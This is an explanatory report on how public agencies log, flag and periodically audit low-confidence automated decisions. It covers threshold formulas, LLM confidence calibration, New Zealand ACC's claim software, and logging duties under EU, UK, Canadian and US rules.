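# Audit logs and periodic review of low-confidence automated decisions by public agencies

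## What low-confidence automated decisions are and why agencies record them

Public agencies use software to decide who receives a benefit, a visa or a tax refund, or to recommend a decision to an official. Some programs apply fixed rules, while others use machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. Some outputs are far less certain than others. An agency can send the doubtful ones to an official, record what happened to every case, and later check a sample.

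In the wide sense used here, an automated decision is any decision about a person that software makes or proposes. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) defines the term in much the same way, and includes cases where a program only supplies information that an official partly relies on. The special rules in European data protection law are narrower and cover only decisions that software makes without real human involvement.

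Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, which estimates how likely the output is to be right. The score is useful only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of outputs with a score of 0.9 are right, and likewise for other scores. The agency sets a threshold, and the system flags any case that scores below it and sends it to an official. Other rules can also flag a case, such as one requiring an official to see every claim involving a child in care. Unflagged cases go through without an official looking at them. An output with a low score may still be right. In a well-calibrated system, about 72 of every 100 outputs with a score of 0.72 are right, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

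### One claim from application to appeal

A hypothetical agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. Its software decides 90,000 of them automatically and flags the other 10,000 for officials, who have 40 to read each working day, assuming 250 working days a year. The agency bought the software so that officials would not have to read all 400 claims a day.

In March, a warehouse worker applies to a public agency for housing benefit. The software compares the worker's payslips with tax records, calculates an income just over the limit and proposes a refusal with a confidence score of 0.72. The agency set its threshold at 0.90 after weighing the harm from mistakes against the time officials would spend on reviews. The system therefore withholds the refusal and places the claim in a queue.

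In the next step, the case review, an official examines one flagged case, normally before the agency issues the decision. The official opens the payslips, notices that the tax record counts holiday pay as regular wages, corrects the income figure for February and awards the benefit. This decision is an override because it differs from the system's output.

Each of these steps adds an entry to the audit log, the time-ordered record of automated decisions and everything people or programs later do to them. One entry contains the proposed refusal and its score, another contains the flag, and another contains the official's override and the reason for it. Together, the entries about this worker's claim make up the decision record.

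The worker thinks the award is too small and appeals in April. The person who hears the appeal reads the decision record and finds that the official corrected February's income but left the same mistake in January's. The agency pays the difference and records the payment in the log as well.

In the summer the agency runs a periodic audit, a scheduled check of a sample of past decisions, both flagged and unflagged, to measure how the system performs. The sample includes the worker's case. The auditor does not reopen it because the appeal has already settled the award, but records one wrong output with a low confidence score and one case review that caught half of the problem.

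Suppose a second person applied the same March morning, also with holiday pay in the tax record but with tidier paperwork. The software refused that claim with a score of 0.97, and no official read it. Unless this applicant appeals or the audit happens to select the case, nobody will find the mistake. If 2% of the agency's unflagged decisions were wrong, there would be 1,800 wrong decisions a year that the officials reviewing the flagged queue would not see.

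### Checking one decision and checking the system

The appeal and the audit used the same log for different purposes. Cobbe and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built their framework around these two uses. They call a decision process reviewable if the organisation keeps the records needed to assess both individual decisions and the process as a whole.

The idea comes from English administrative law, which governs how public bodies make decisions. A court reviewing an official's decision mostly examines how the official reached it, rather than whether the outcome was right. It checks whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and whether the facts were accurate. A court can review an automated decision in the same way without understanding the inside of the model. It needs to know which factors the designers selected, what data went in for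 this person, what came out, and what the official did with the output. In the warehouse worker's case, a reader of the record could spot the holiday pay without any knowledge of machine learning.

The framework divides the life of a system into four stages, and each calls for its own records:

- Commissioning covers the definition of the problem, the impact assessment and the purchase.
- Model building covers the collection and preparation of data, then training and testing.
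- Decision-making covers deployment, daily use and the consequences of decisions.
- Investigation covers audits and the disclosure of records to outsiders.

An appeal requires detailed records of one case: the data as they stood on the day, the software version, the score, and the official's changes and reasons. Most of these come from the third stage. An audit requires a sample drawn from a complete list of decisions, including the 90,000 that no official saw. The list has to include the same facts in the same form for each decision, along with later events such as appeals. An audit also requires documents that aren't part of any claimant's file, such as the test results from before launch or the memo explaining why the agency chose 0.90.

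An American dispute that Cobbe and colleagues recount shows why good individual files are not enough. Critics accused a model that predicts reoffending of racial bias because its false alarms fell unevenly: of the defendants who committed no further crime, it had rated black people as medium or high risk at more than double the rate for white people. The developers answered that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at broadly the same rate. An auditor could not have found either pattern in a single defendant's file, however complete. A system generally cannot satisfy both ideas of fairness, because they conflict mathematically, so an auditor also needs a record of which one the developers chose. Group figures are not enough on their own either, since the warehouse worker could not learn from a very low error rate across 100,000 claims whether the refusal was one of the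 errors.

Cobbe and colleagues argue that agencies should record information that is relevant to whoever is owed an account, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will read it, rather than record everything. A claimant and a statistician will therefore need different extracts from the same log. Recording everything takes storage, but it also creates two larger problems. Reviewers who face too much material cannot find what matters, and a detailed file on a vulnerable person can do harm if it leaks or if the police take an interest in it.

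The paper also insists that logs record what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. If the invented agency's manual tells officials to open the payslips in every case review, only a log of which documents they opened can show whether they do. The paper is a proposal and does not test whether agencies that keep such records make fewer mistakes. It also accepts that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them.

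### Whom the laws bind, and since when

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, binds providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them. A public agency is usually a deployer. The Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, and Annex III lists many that agencies use for public benefits, policing and migration.

Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisors were running late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

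The amendment kept a separate deadline for the public sector. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows the old and new wording together, and both give providers and deployers of high-risk systems "intended to be used by public authorities" until 2 August 2030 to comply. If a system was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act generally applies to it only once its design changes significantly, but a system meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if it hasn't changed. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the grace period applies to the type and model, so an agency could install a new copy of an older, unchanged product in 2029 and still have until August 2030.

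The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It binds controllers, the organisations, public or private, that determine why and how to process personal data. Its Article 22, which the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling* quotes, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. (The ICO is the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.)

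The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which also bind controllers. *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the new articles into force on 5 February 2026.

According to AGORA's copy of the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, the directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and required compliance a year later. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers systems that departments developed, bought or significantly modified after 1 April 2020.

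*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave US federal executive agencies 365 days to document a set of minimum practices for high-impact AI. Vought issued it as memorandum M-25-21, dated 3 April 2025, as director of the White House budget office. It does not bind state agencies, such as the Michigan unemployment agency whose fraud software wrongly accused thousands of claimants.

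These boundaries divide the invented agency's caseload differently. The UK rules depend on whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), interprets this strictly: a trained person with authority to change the outcome must assess the case before the decision takes effect. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), cites EU guidelines that interpret the original GDPR similarly. On that reading, the 10,000 flagged claims fall outside the special rules if the case reviews are genuine, and the 90,000 unflagged claims fall under them. A periodic audit does not change this, since the ICO holds that spot checks leave the unchecked decisions without human involvement. A British agency's choice of threshold therefore also determines how many of its decisions carry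 the extra legal safeguards.

Canada's directive would cover all 100,000 claims because it applies to partial as well as full automation. It can also cover software that only follows rules, if the software replaces or assists a person's judgement. M-25-21 also applies whether or not an official is involved, but it excludes systems that run entirely on rules written by people.

### Where a duty to review uncertain outputs comes from

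These rules hardly mention confidence scores. The scores do not appear in the AI Act's article on deployers, Article 22 of the GDPR or its British replacements, the 2023 text of Canada's directive, or the minimum practices in M-25-21. An agency therefore has to work out from more general duties whether it must log and review its uncertain outputs.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists what the AI Act requires of deployers of high-risk systems: assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor how the system operates, and keep the logs it generates automatically. Case review fits under oversight and periodic audits fit under monitoring, though the article does not explicitly require either. These duties do not apply to Annex III systems before December 2027.

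*Rights of the data subject*, a chapter of the UK GDPR, requires controllers to tell people about significant decisions taken solely by automated means, and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The chapter does not mention logs, but the right to contest implies a need for them, because an agency would struggle to answer a challenge without a record of the decision. The ICO's draft comes closer to an explicit rule by advising organisations to record how a human took part in each decision.

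Canada and the United States both have something closer to a periodic audit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to document their systems' decisions and monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis". In the United States, Vought requires periodic human review of high-impact AI where feasible. Affected people must also have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. These qualifiers give agencies considerable discretion.

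None of these provisions sets a score below which an official must look at a case. The invented agency chose 0.90 itself, and an auditor will have nothing to check that number against unless the agency records who chose it and on what evidence.

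## How confidence scores and thresholds decide which cases are flagged

Whether 0.90 is a good threshold for the invented agency depends on how closely its scores match results and on what a mistake costs.

### Where a score comes from

The simplest scores come from statistical classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. Logistic regression, a common type, gives each fact about a case a weight, adds the weights and converts the total, s, into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). A claim with a total of 4 gets a probability of 0.98. One suspicious word with a weight of −2 would lower the total to 2 and the probability to 0.88.

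Language models produce text in tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single digits, and calculate a probability for every possible next token. Suppose a model reads the number 4187 from a scanned page, one digit per token, with probabilities of 0.999, 0.62, 0.998 and 0.997. The average is just over 0.90, so with a threshold of 0.90 the number passes if the developer uses the average, but goes to an official if the developer uses the lowest probability.

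Munim, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records*, tested several such methods on a system now in government use in Bangladesh. They measured how often a correct field scored higher than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance. Using the lowest token probability as the score gave 92% to 97%. Using the first token's probability gave only 53% to 64% on the registers' index pages, because the misread digit is often not the first one. Staff check every page, but a page gets only a quick check if all its fields score at least 0.99 and no validation rule has triggered a warning. In a test of the score rule alone, 53% of index pages from villages outside the training data passed, and 99.3% of those were entirely correct.

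*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many commercial services do not disclose token probabilities. An agency can instead instruct the model to give a number from 0 to 100, called its stated confidence, with its answer. It can also ask the same question several times and count how many answers agree. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a study of software that reads invoices and order forms, includes a test with five readings of each document. If four of the five match, the score is 0.8.

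These methods can all miss a fault in the document itself. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) gives the example of errors from text-recognition software, which turns an image into characters. If the software misreads a 3 as an 8, a language model can copy the 8 with a probability close to 1. The paper's system therefore also uses the quality of the image and a comparison between two separate readings.

### How well language models' scores match results

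Researchers measure calibration in several ways. To calculate expected calibration error, they sort outputs into bands by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of right answers in each band, and average the gaps. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower values are better on both measures.

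*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Average stated confidence was 88%, but only 79% of the answers were right. The gap was largest on hard questions. When the models predicted a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34%, but the true probability was about 10%. On the easiest tests, their confidence was too low. An agency that relies on stated confidence to flag cases may therefore miss errors in the hard cases that most need an official's review.

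ConfidenceBench covers 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among four options and always giving a confidence of 25% would earn a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. The questions included mental arithmetic puzzles and the exact wording of novels, so the ranking may not carry over to benefit claims.

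*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports a test that is closer to office work. On questions about charts and tables, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged about 98% confidence, but GPT-5.6-sol got 97% right and Gemini got 84%. In a separate test on invented financial files, Gemini's accuracy fell from 85% to 68% when Sánchez added irrelevant documents. That test had only 41 questions, but a real claimant's file also contains many irrelevant documents.

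Confidence scores that are too high can still be useful if they put cases in roughly the right order. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open mathematical conjectures. Its estimates of its chances of success were far too high, but they tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve. An agency can correct such scores with histogram binning, one of several methods listed in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). This method replaces the scores in each band with the share of outputs in that band that turned out right. If outputs with a score of 0.95 are right 86% of the time, their new score is 0.86. The agency needs a sample of cases with known right answers, and the correction may fail on cases unlike those in the sample.

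Correcting confidence scores cannot help if nearly all of them are the same. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small language models give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Agencies that must keep personal data on their own computers may have to use small models. The model in Bangladesh is small, but its token probabilities still separated correct outputs from incorrect ones well, so these agencies have good reason to choose software that shows token probabilities.

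### Flagging without a score

Software that only applies fixed rules doesn't produce a confidence score. A program that compares income with a limit, for example, issues the same refusal whether the payslips are complete or half of them are missing. The agency therefore has to set other triggers for review, such as a missing document, conflicting records, or any outcome that leaves the person worse off.

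These triggers are also useful alongside a score. A rule that flags any claim where payslips and tax records disagree would have caught the holiday-pay mistake that the invented agency's software made with a score of 0.97. A rule that flags every refusal would also have caught it, but if the agency refuses 30,000 claims a year, its officials would have to read 120 refusals each working day, compared with the 40 cases they read now. In Bangladesh, one rule checks for duplicate plot numbers on a page. Such rules can send a page to full review but can never exempt one from it, so a badly written rule wastes time without letting errors through.

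### Working out a threshold

The standard method goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Under Chow's rule, a program gives its most likely answer only if that answer's probability is high enough. Otherwise it rejects the case, which here means passing it to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a version with two possible answers. If a rejection is treated as 0.2 times as bad as an error, the program answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, adds that a rejection must be treated as less bad than an error, or it would be better never to reject anything.

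Officials who review flagged cases also make mistakes. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for this by counting the expert's errors as well as the cost of consulting the expert. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies one model passing cases to another and proves that passing a case on is best when the expected reduction in errors outweighs the cost of doing so.

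For an agency, let p be the score, C the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of a review and e the share of reviewed cases that the official gets wrong. If the agency issues the decision automatically, the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If an official reviews it, the expected cost is c + eC. The agency should therefore refer the case when

(1 − p)C > c + eC, which is the same as p < 1 − e − c/C.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the invented agency and its claimants 400 pounds on average, a review costs 20 pounds, and officials get 2% of reviewed cases wrong. The threshold is then 1 − 0.02 − 20/400 = 0.93. The warehouse worker's refusal had a score of 0.72, so issuing it automatically had an expected cost of 112 pounds, against 28 pounds with a review. A decision with a score of 0.97 has an expected cost of only 12 pounds if issued automatically, so the agency issues it without review.

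The agency's actual threshold of 0.90 would be right if a wrong decision cost 250 pounds. The formula does not establish the true cost, but it shows what the agency must have assumed, and an auditor can ask whether 250 pounds is a reasonable estimate of the cost of wrongly refusing housing benefit. If some wrongful refusals end in eviction and the average cost is 2,000 pounds, the threshold for refusals rises to 0.97. A mistaken award might cost much less, and the formula allows a separate threshold for each outcome.

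The result also depends on calibration. Suppose the agency used a language model whose stated confidence was nine points too high at every level, the average gap that Michael and colleagues found. A case would then need a score of 1.02, above the maximum of 1, to have a true probability of 0.93, so every case should go to an official. The formula also assumes that officials are equally accurate on every case, but they may do worse on the difficult ones, which are more likely to reach them.

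Some developers set a maximum error rate so that they don't have to quantify the harm from mistakes. They choose the lowest threshold that keeps errors among accepted cases below, say, 1% in a set of test cases. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* adds a statistical test so that the limit is likely to hold for new cases of the same kind. Munim and colleagues show why the extra test helps. The lowest threshold that achieved 99% accuracy in one set of villages was 0.965, but it achieved only 98.7% in another set. A stricter statistical method gave a threshold of 0.989, which achieved 99.2% in the second set.

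### ACC's Cover Decision Service

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) runs a public no-fault insurance scheme for injuries. It accepted 2,103,485 new claims in 2025, according to its *Injury claim statistics*. Until September 2018, staff reviewed every claim by hand, although they accepted about 96% of them. A technical report by ACC (2018) describes the Cover Decision Service, the software that took over the straightforward claims.

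The developers built ACC's logistic regression models on 12 million anonymised claims from 2010 to 2016. The main model estimates the probability that ACC would accept a claim. Because refusals were rare, the developers raised the share of refusals in the training data from 4% to 15% so that the model had enough examples. The diagnosis counts for more than all the other inputs combined. Those include the delay in making the claim, certain words in the description of the accident, and how often ACC accepted earlier claims from the same doctor or other treatment provider. The developers excluded gender and ethnicity from the inputs.

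If a claim lists several diagnoses, each gets its own score, and one low score is enough to flag the claim. Someone who reports an ankle sprain and alcohol poisoning will probably have to wait for a member of staff. For any diagnosis with fewer than 30 past claims, the developers set the weight to −1234.5, which brings the score almost to zero and guarantees that a person decides the claim. Separate rules based on injury codes and keywords send claims for deaths, mental injuries and other specialist claims to the right teams.

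The system accepts claims that score above the threshold. If a claim scores just below it, a second model estimates how complex and expensive the claim will be, and the system accepts it if it is likely to be cheap. ACC's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) explains that investigating such a claim can cost more than paying it. The threshold formula also favours accepting cheap claims. If a review costs 20 and a mistake costs only 40, with e still at 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.48. The remaining claims go to staff, who do not see the scores.

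Before launch, ACC tested the main model on claims from the second half of 2016 and published the number of accepted diagnoses that it later declined at each threshold. Subtracting each line of its results from the next gives the rate within each band of scores:

| Score | Diagnoses | Later declined | Share declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 99.91% | 12,840 | 2 | 0.02% |
| 99.43% to 99.91% | 77,039 | 130 | 0.17% |
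| 99.09% to 99.43% | 12,839 | 86 | 0.67% |
| 97.73% to 99.09% | 12,840 | 191 | 1.49% |

The scores were well calibrated in this range. In the lowest band, for example, they implied that ACC would decline 0.9% to 2.3% of the diagnoses, and it declined 1.5%. Most of these declined diagnoses were not mistakes by the model, since ACC often received new information after accepting the claim.

Calibration here means agreement with ACC's own decisions. The privacy assessment states that the model predicts the organisation's behaviour. If staff had routinely accepted a type of injury that the law does not cover, the model would give such claims high scores, and comparing its scores with past decisions would not reveal the error.

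### What a ban on automatic refusals prevents

The service "can only approve claims, it cannot decline them", according to ACC's *Claims approval process*, so nobody can lose cover through a confident error that no official has seen. ACC pays for any claim the system wrongly accepts, and it expects a wrongly flagged claim to take a day or so longer. Claimants are also legally protected if their claims get stuck in the queue, because under ACC's *Cover decision timeframes policy* a claim counts as approved if ACC misses the deadline for deciding it.

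The ban does not ensure that officials' refusals are correct or that waiting times are even. The model uses each provider's record, so two people with the same sprain can get different scores if they went to different clinics. The ban also covers only the first decision, whether ACC accepts the injury, so a person whose claim the software accepted within minutes can still lose weekly payments months later.

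ACC now uses a different AI tool, HICO, at that later stage. Bradley (2026), in *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider*, reported on internal documents about HICO, which uses the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read the files of people receiving weekly compensation for minor injuries. In its trial, HICO sorted claims into "suspend", "client on track" and "cannot assess", and those marked "suspend" went to staff. Clinical advisers recommended suspension in 23.5% of the claims reviewed with HICO, compared with about 15% when staff picked the claims themselves.

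HICO has flagged about 2,100 claims since June 2026, and ACC says people make all the decisions. *ACC defends AI assessment tool amid surge in claim suspensions* (Walton, 2026) reports that, according to ACC's deputy chief executive Michael Frampton, half of the reviews led to no change. The others led to increased, modified or suspended entitlements, but Frampton could not say how many people had gained or lost. Both ACC tools leave refusals to people. The Cover Decision Service flags claims it cannot confidently approve, whereas HICO flags people whose payments might stop, so a HICO flag is much riskier for the claimant.

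### Errors that flagging misses

A threshold cannot catch errors with high scores. Reviews of the Cover Decision Service from 2019 and 2020, which ACC (2022) released under New Zealand's Official Information Act, report that ACC's quality checks had found only a few wrongly accepted claims. In most of them, the accident described could not have caused the injury, and the service had no way to detect this. A somewhat higher threshold would not reliably help, because the score does not measure whether the claimant's account makes sense.

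A badly chosen default can also stop a threshold from flagging cases. Another ACC program, which fills in data fields about each accident's cause, was supposed to leave a field to staff if no option reached 50%. But its developers had set a default option in each mandatory field above 50% from the start, so many claims received the default. About 95% of claims went through without manual entry, which looked like success, but the data became so unreliable that ACC had to change 31 of the 229 models. The fields did not affect whether ACC accepted a claim, but they fed into its injury statistics.

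Scores can be well calibrated on average but poorly calibrated for a particular group. The invented agency might have 10,000 decisions with a score of 0.95, of which 95% are right. Of these, 9,000 concern people with steady jobs and are right 96% of the time, while 1,000 concern seasonal workers and are right only 86% of the time. A decision about a seasonal worker is more than three times as likely to be wrong, and by the formula an official should review all 1,000 cases, but none are flagged because their scores are above the threshold of 0.93. Munim and colleagues found a real difference of this kind between villages. In 5 of the 15, fewer than 99% of the pages that passed were correct. They recommend starting with a stricter threshold in any new village and auditing the pages that get only a quick check.

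ACC checked for bias before launch and found similar acceptance rates across ethnic groups and for men and women. Later reviews found no significant differences in the share of claims accepted automatically. These comparisons are useful but do not test calibration, because two groups can have the same rate of automatic acceptance and very different error rates.

Errors can also be more common for one outcome than another. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and rejections when the probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each category. An agency could require a higher score for refusals if they turn out to be less reliable than their scores suggest.

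A change in the law can make the scores wrong as soon as it takes effect. If parliament raises the income limit for housing benefit on 1 April, a model trained on the previous year's decisions will keep refusing people just above the old limit, with the same high scores as before. ACC's privacy assessment suggests sending the affected claims to staff until there are enough new decisions to retrain the model, or asking a panel of experts to decide old claims again under the new law and retraining the model on those decisions. Either way, somebody has to notice that the law affects the model, because the scores will not show it.

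An agency may also change its threshold because it is short of staff. When ACC launched the Cover Decision Service, the system accepted about 70% of non-specialist claims automatically, and the rest put considerable pressure on the staff who assessed them. ACC lowered the thresholds after four weeks and again in early 2019, which raised the share to 90%. It aimed for 95% during the 2020 lockdown, then 93%, then 95% again to support "new ways of working". The 2020 review warned against lowering the acceptance threshold further.

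ACC also had evidence that the automatic decisions were accurate, so staffing was not its only reason. Still, in its pre-launch test, a lower threshold let more mistakes through. Moving from 70% to 90% added 25,679 diagnoses to the automatic group, and ACC later declined about 1.1% of them, compared with 0.15% of those already in the group. For ACC, a mistake mostly meant an unnecessary payment. An agency that issues refusals automatically would wrongly refuse more claimants if it lowered its threshold to make up for a staff shortage.

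### Why agencies must record threshold changes

Explaining why a case was not flagged requires knowing which threshold applied that day. The summary of ACC's 2019 review dates the second threshold change to January 2019, but a later page gives February, so someone whose claim arrived in late January could not tell from the review which threshold the system had used.

In another set of ACC models, the same score could lead to different outcomes at different times. One of these models estimates the probability that an injured person without a job will need help such as home care or equipment. In October 2020, ACC assigned people to case management if this probability was above 30%, and in April 2021 it raised the threshold to 90%. A person with a probability of 60% would have qualified before the change, but afterward would have had no case management until they or their doctor contacted ACC,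 unless another rule applied. ACC's list of these thresholds gives the months and values but no reasons.

Unrecorded changes also distort the measurement of errors. Suppose the invented agency raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.93, and 5,000 claims a year that used to go through automatically now go to officials. If the software's decisions on 8.5% of those claims are wrong, 425 errors a year move out of the automatic group. The error rate in that group falls from 2% to about 1.6%, although the software has not improved. An auditor who did not know about the change could easily conclude that it had.

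The agency should therefore log the old and new thresholds, the exact time of the change, who approved it, and why. If the reason was a shortage of officials, the agency should record that, because a threshold that it lowered for an emergency can easily stay in place after the emergency ends.

The same applies to changes that have the effect of a new threshold. The first version of HICO flagged roughly 80% of trial claims for possible suspension, and staff checks found false positives. ACC changed the selection criteria and the prompts (the written instructions to the language model), and the third version flagged about half. ACC has withheld the prompts' wording, so outsiders cannot see which instructions lowered the share. An agency that uses a language model this way needs to keep every version of the prompt and the dates it was in use.

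## What the log records about each decision

Besides the history of thresholds and prompts, the log needs the facts of each person's case.

### A refusal that an official overturns

On Monday 2 March 2026, a hospital cleaner applies to the invented agency for housing benefit. The tax record lists wages from two employers. The software adds them up, finds an income of 435 pounds a week against a limit of 420, and proposes a refusal with a score of 0.88. Two days later, an official finds a letter in the file from the second employer, which confirms that the job ended in January, and awards the benefit. The complete decision record looks like this:

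| Field | Question | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier and times | Which case is this, and when did each step happen? | HB-26-018842. Application 2 March 2026, 09:14; output 09:15; review opened 4 March, 10:31; decision 10:52 |
| Input data and source | Which facts did the software use, and where did they come from? | Wages of 330 and 105 pounds a week, from the tax record of 2 March; rent of 190 pounds a week, from the tenancy agreement |
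| Model and rule versions | Which software produced the output? | Income model 4.2; income-limit rule of 1 April 2025 (420 pounds a week) |
| Output | What did the software propose? | Refusal: income of 435 pounds is over the limit |
| Score | How likely was the output to be right? | 0.88 |
| Threshold in force | What score would have avoided a review? | 0.90 |
| Reason for the flag | Why did an official see the case? | Score below threshold; no other rule applied |
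| Reviewer | Who decided, and with what authority? | Official 0417, benefits officer, with power to award or refuse |
| Evidence seen | Which documents did the official open? | Tax record, 10:32; tenancy agreement, 10:36; second employer's letter, 10:41 |
| Final outcome | What did the agency decide? | Override: award of 72 pounds a week from 2 March |
| Reasons | Why did it decide that? | "Job paying 105 pounds ended on 30 January (employer's letter). Income is 330 pounds, under the limit." |
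| Notice sent | What did the agency tell the claimant, and when? | Award letter with appeal instructions, by post, 5 March |
| Later corrections | What changed afterwards, and why? | 19 March, official 0388: new start date of 23 February, because the claimant first telephoned that day; 72 pounds in arrears |

The record of an unflagged claim has the same fields, with "none" entered for the reason for the flag, the reviewer and the evidence seen. If these fields were blank, a reader could not tell whether no official had reviewed the claim or the software had failed to record the review.

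### How records lose information

The input field has to preserve the figures as they stood on the day of the decision. Suppose the tax office deletes the cleaner's second job from its database on 10 March. If the log contains only a link to that database, an auditor who follows it in July will find a single wage of 330 pounds and no reason for the proposed refusal. The agency can prevent this by copying the figures it used into the log or by citing a dated version of the tax record.

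A version number helps only if someone has kept that version of the software. The 2023 text of Canada's directive, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, requires departments that license proprietary software for automated decisions to obtain and safeguard every released version. The government must also keep the right to test those versions for an audit, an investigation or a court case. With version 4.2 of the income model, an auditor could rerun the cleaner's claim and check whether it is still refused.

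The log should record the threshold beside the score, since with a threshold of 0.85 the agency would have refused the cleaner automatically. If the agency corrects its scores with a method such as histogram binning, the log should contain both the original and corrected scores so that an auditor can check the correction. The log should record the reason for the flag in a separate field, because other rules can flag a case with a high score. An auditor who assumed that every case in the queue had a low score would misjudge how often officials overturn low-confidence outputs.

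The log also needs separate fields for the software's output and the final outcome. If the case system replaces "refuse" with "award" when the official decides, the agency can no longer count how often its officials disagree with the software. Corrections can also erase earlier entries. The original start date of 2 March should stay in the record after 19 March, since it is the date in the letter the cleaner received.

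The case system should fill in the evidence field automatically by recording which documents the official opens and when. An official who opened only the tax record would have seen the same two wages that the software had added up. The log cannot show how carefully an official read the employer's letter, but a gap of eleven minutes between opening it and deciding suggests more care than a gap of eleven seconds.

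The official should write down the reasons when making the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws this requirement from administrative law. US courts judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. A note the official writes in June, after the cleaner has complained, may be accurate, but a reader cannot distinguish it from an excuse.

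### What the law requires

From December 2027, the EU AI Act's *Article 12* will require Annex III systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The logs must serve three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which somebody has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after its release
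- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

All three concern how the system works. For example, an agency could see from the log that refusals doubled after the tax office changed its data format. The article does not list a score or a threshold among the log's required contents, although scores would help an agency monitor its system, since a fall in the average can be an early sign of trouble. For a system that handles benefit claims, the article lists no specific fields, so a provider could argue that daily totals and error messages are enough. An agency that wants the score and threshold for every claim should therefore require them in the purchase contract, especially as Article 86 gives some affected people a right to an explanation.

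The EU AI Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes systems that compare the faces of passers-by with a database. Their logs must contain at least:

- the date and time when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

This list includes the reviewer and any input data that led to a match, but again no score or threshold. If the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the minimum log will not contain that person's image, so an auditor could not use it to count missed matches. An agency that kept full records only of flagged claims would have a similar gap.

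Canada's duty to document decisions is equally general. Section 6.2.8 of the April 2023 text ties it to three other duties: monitoring outcomes, keeping data traceable and protected, and publishing information on how well the system works. The section refers to a broader directive on government services and data for the details. The government has since reviewed the text, so later versions may number the duty differently. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) sets out amendments proposed that November, and GCWiki's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* gives late spring 2025 as the planned publication date.

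An older Australian statute that Brandes cites, the Acts Interpretation Act 1901, comes closer to specifying the fields to record. When another law requires written reasons, they must set out the findings on important questions of fact and refer to the evidence for them. The official's two sentences about the cleaner would probably meet this requirement. A note that said only "income under the limit" would not, because it leaves out the finding about the second job and the letter that supports it.

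### Two logging standards, both still drafts

Technical standards are supposed to supply the details that Article 12 leaves open. If a high-risk system conforms to a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026. By then they had published only one, on quality management.

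CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* contains a draft of EN 18229-1, the European logging standard. CEN sent the draft to national standards bodies for comment on 28 May 2026 and plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027. That would leave providers about six months before the duties for Annex III systems begin.

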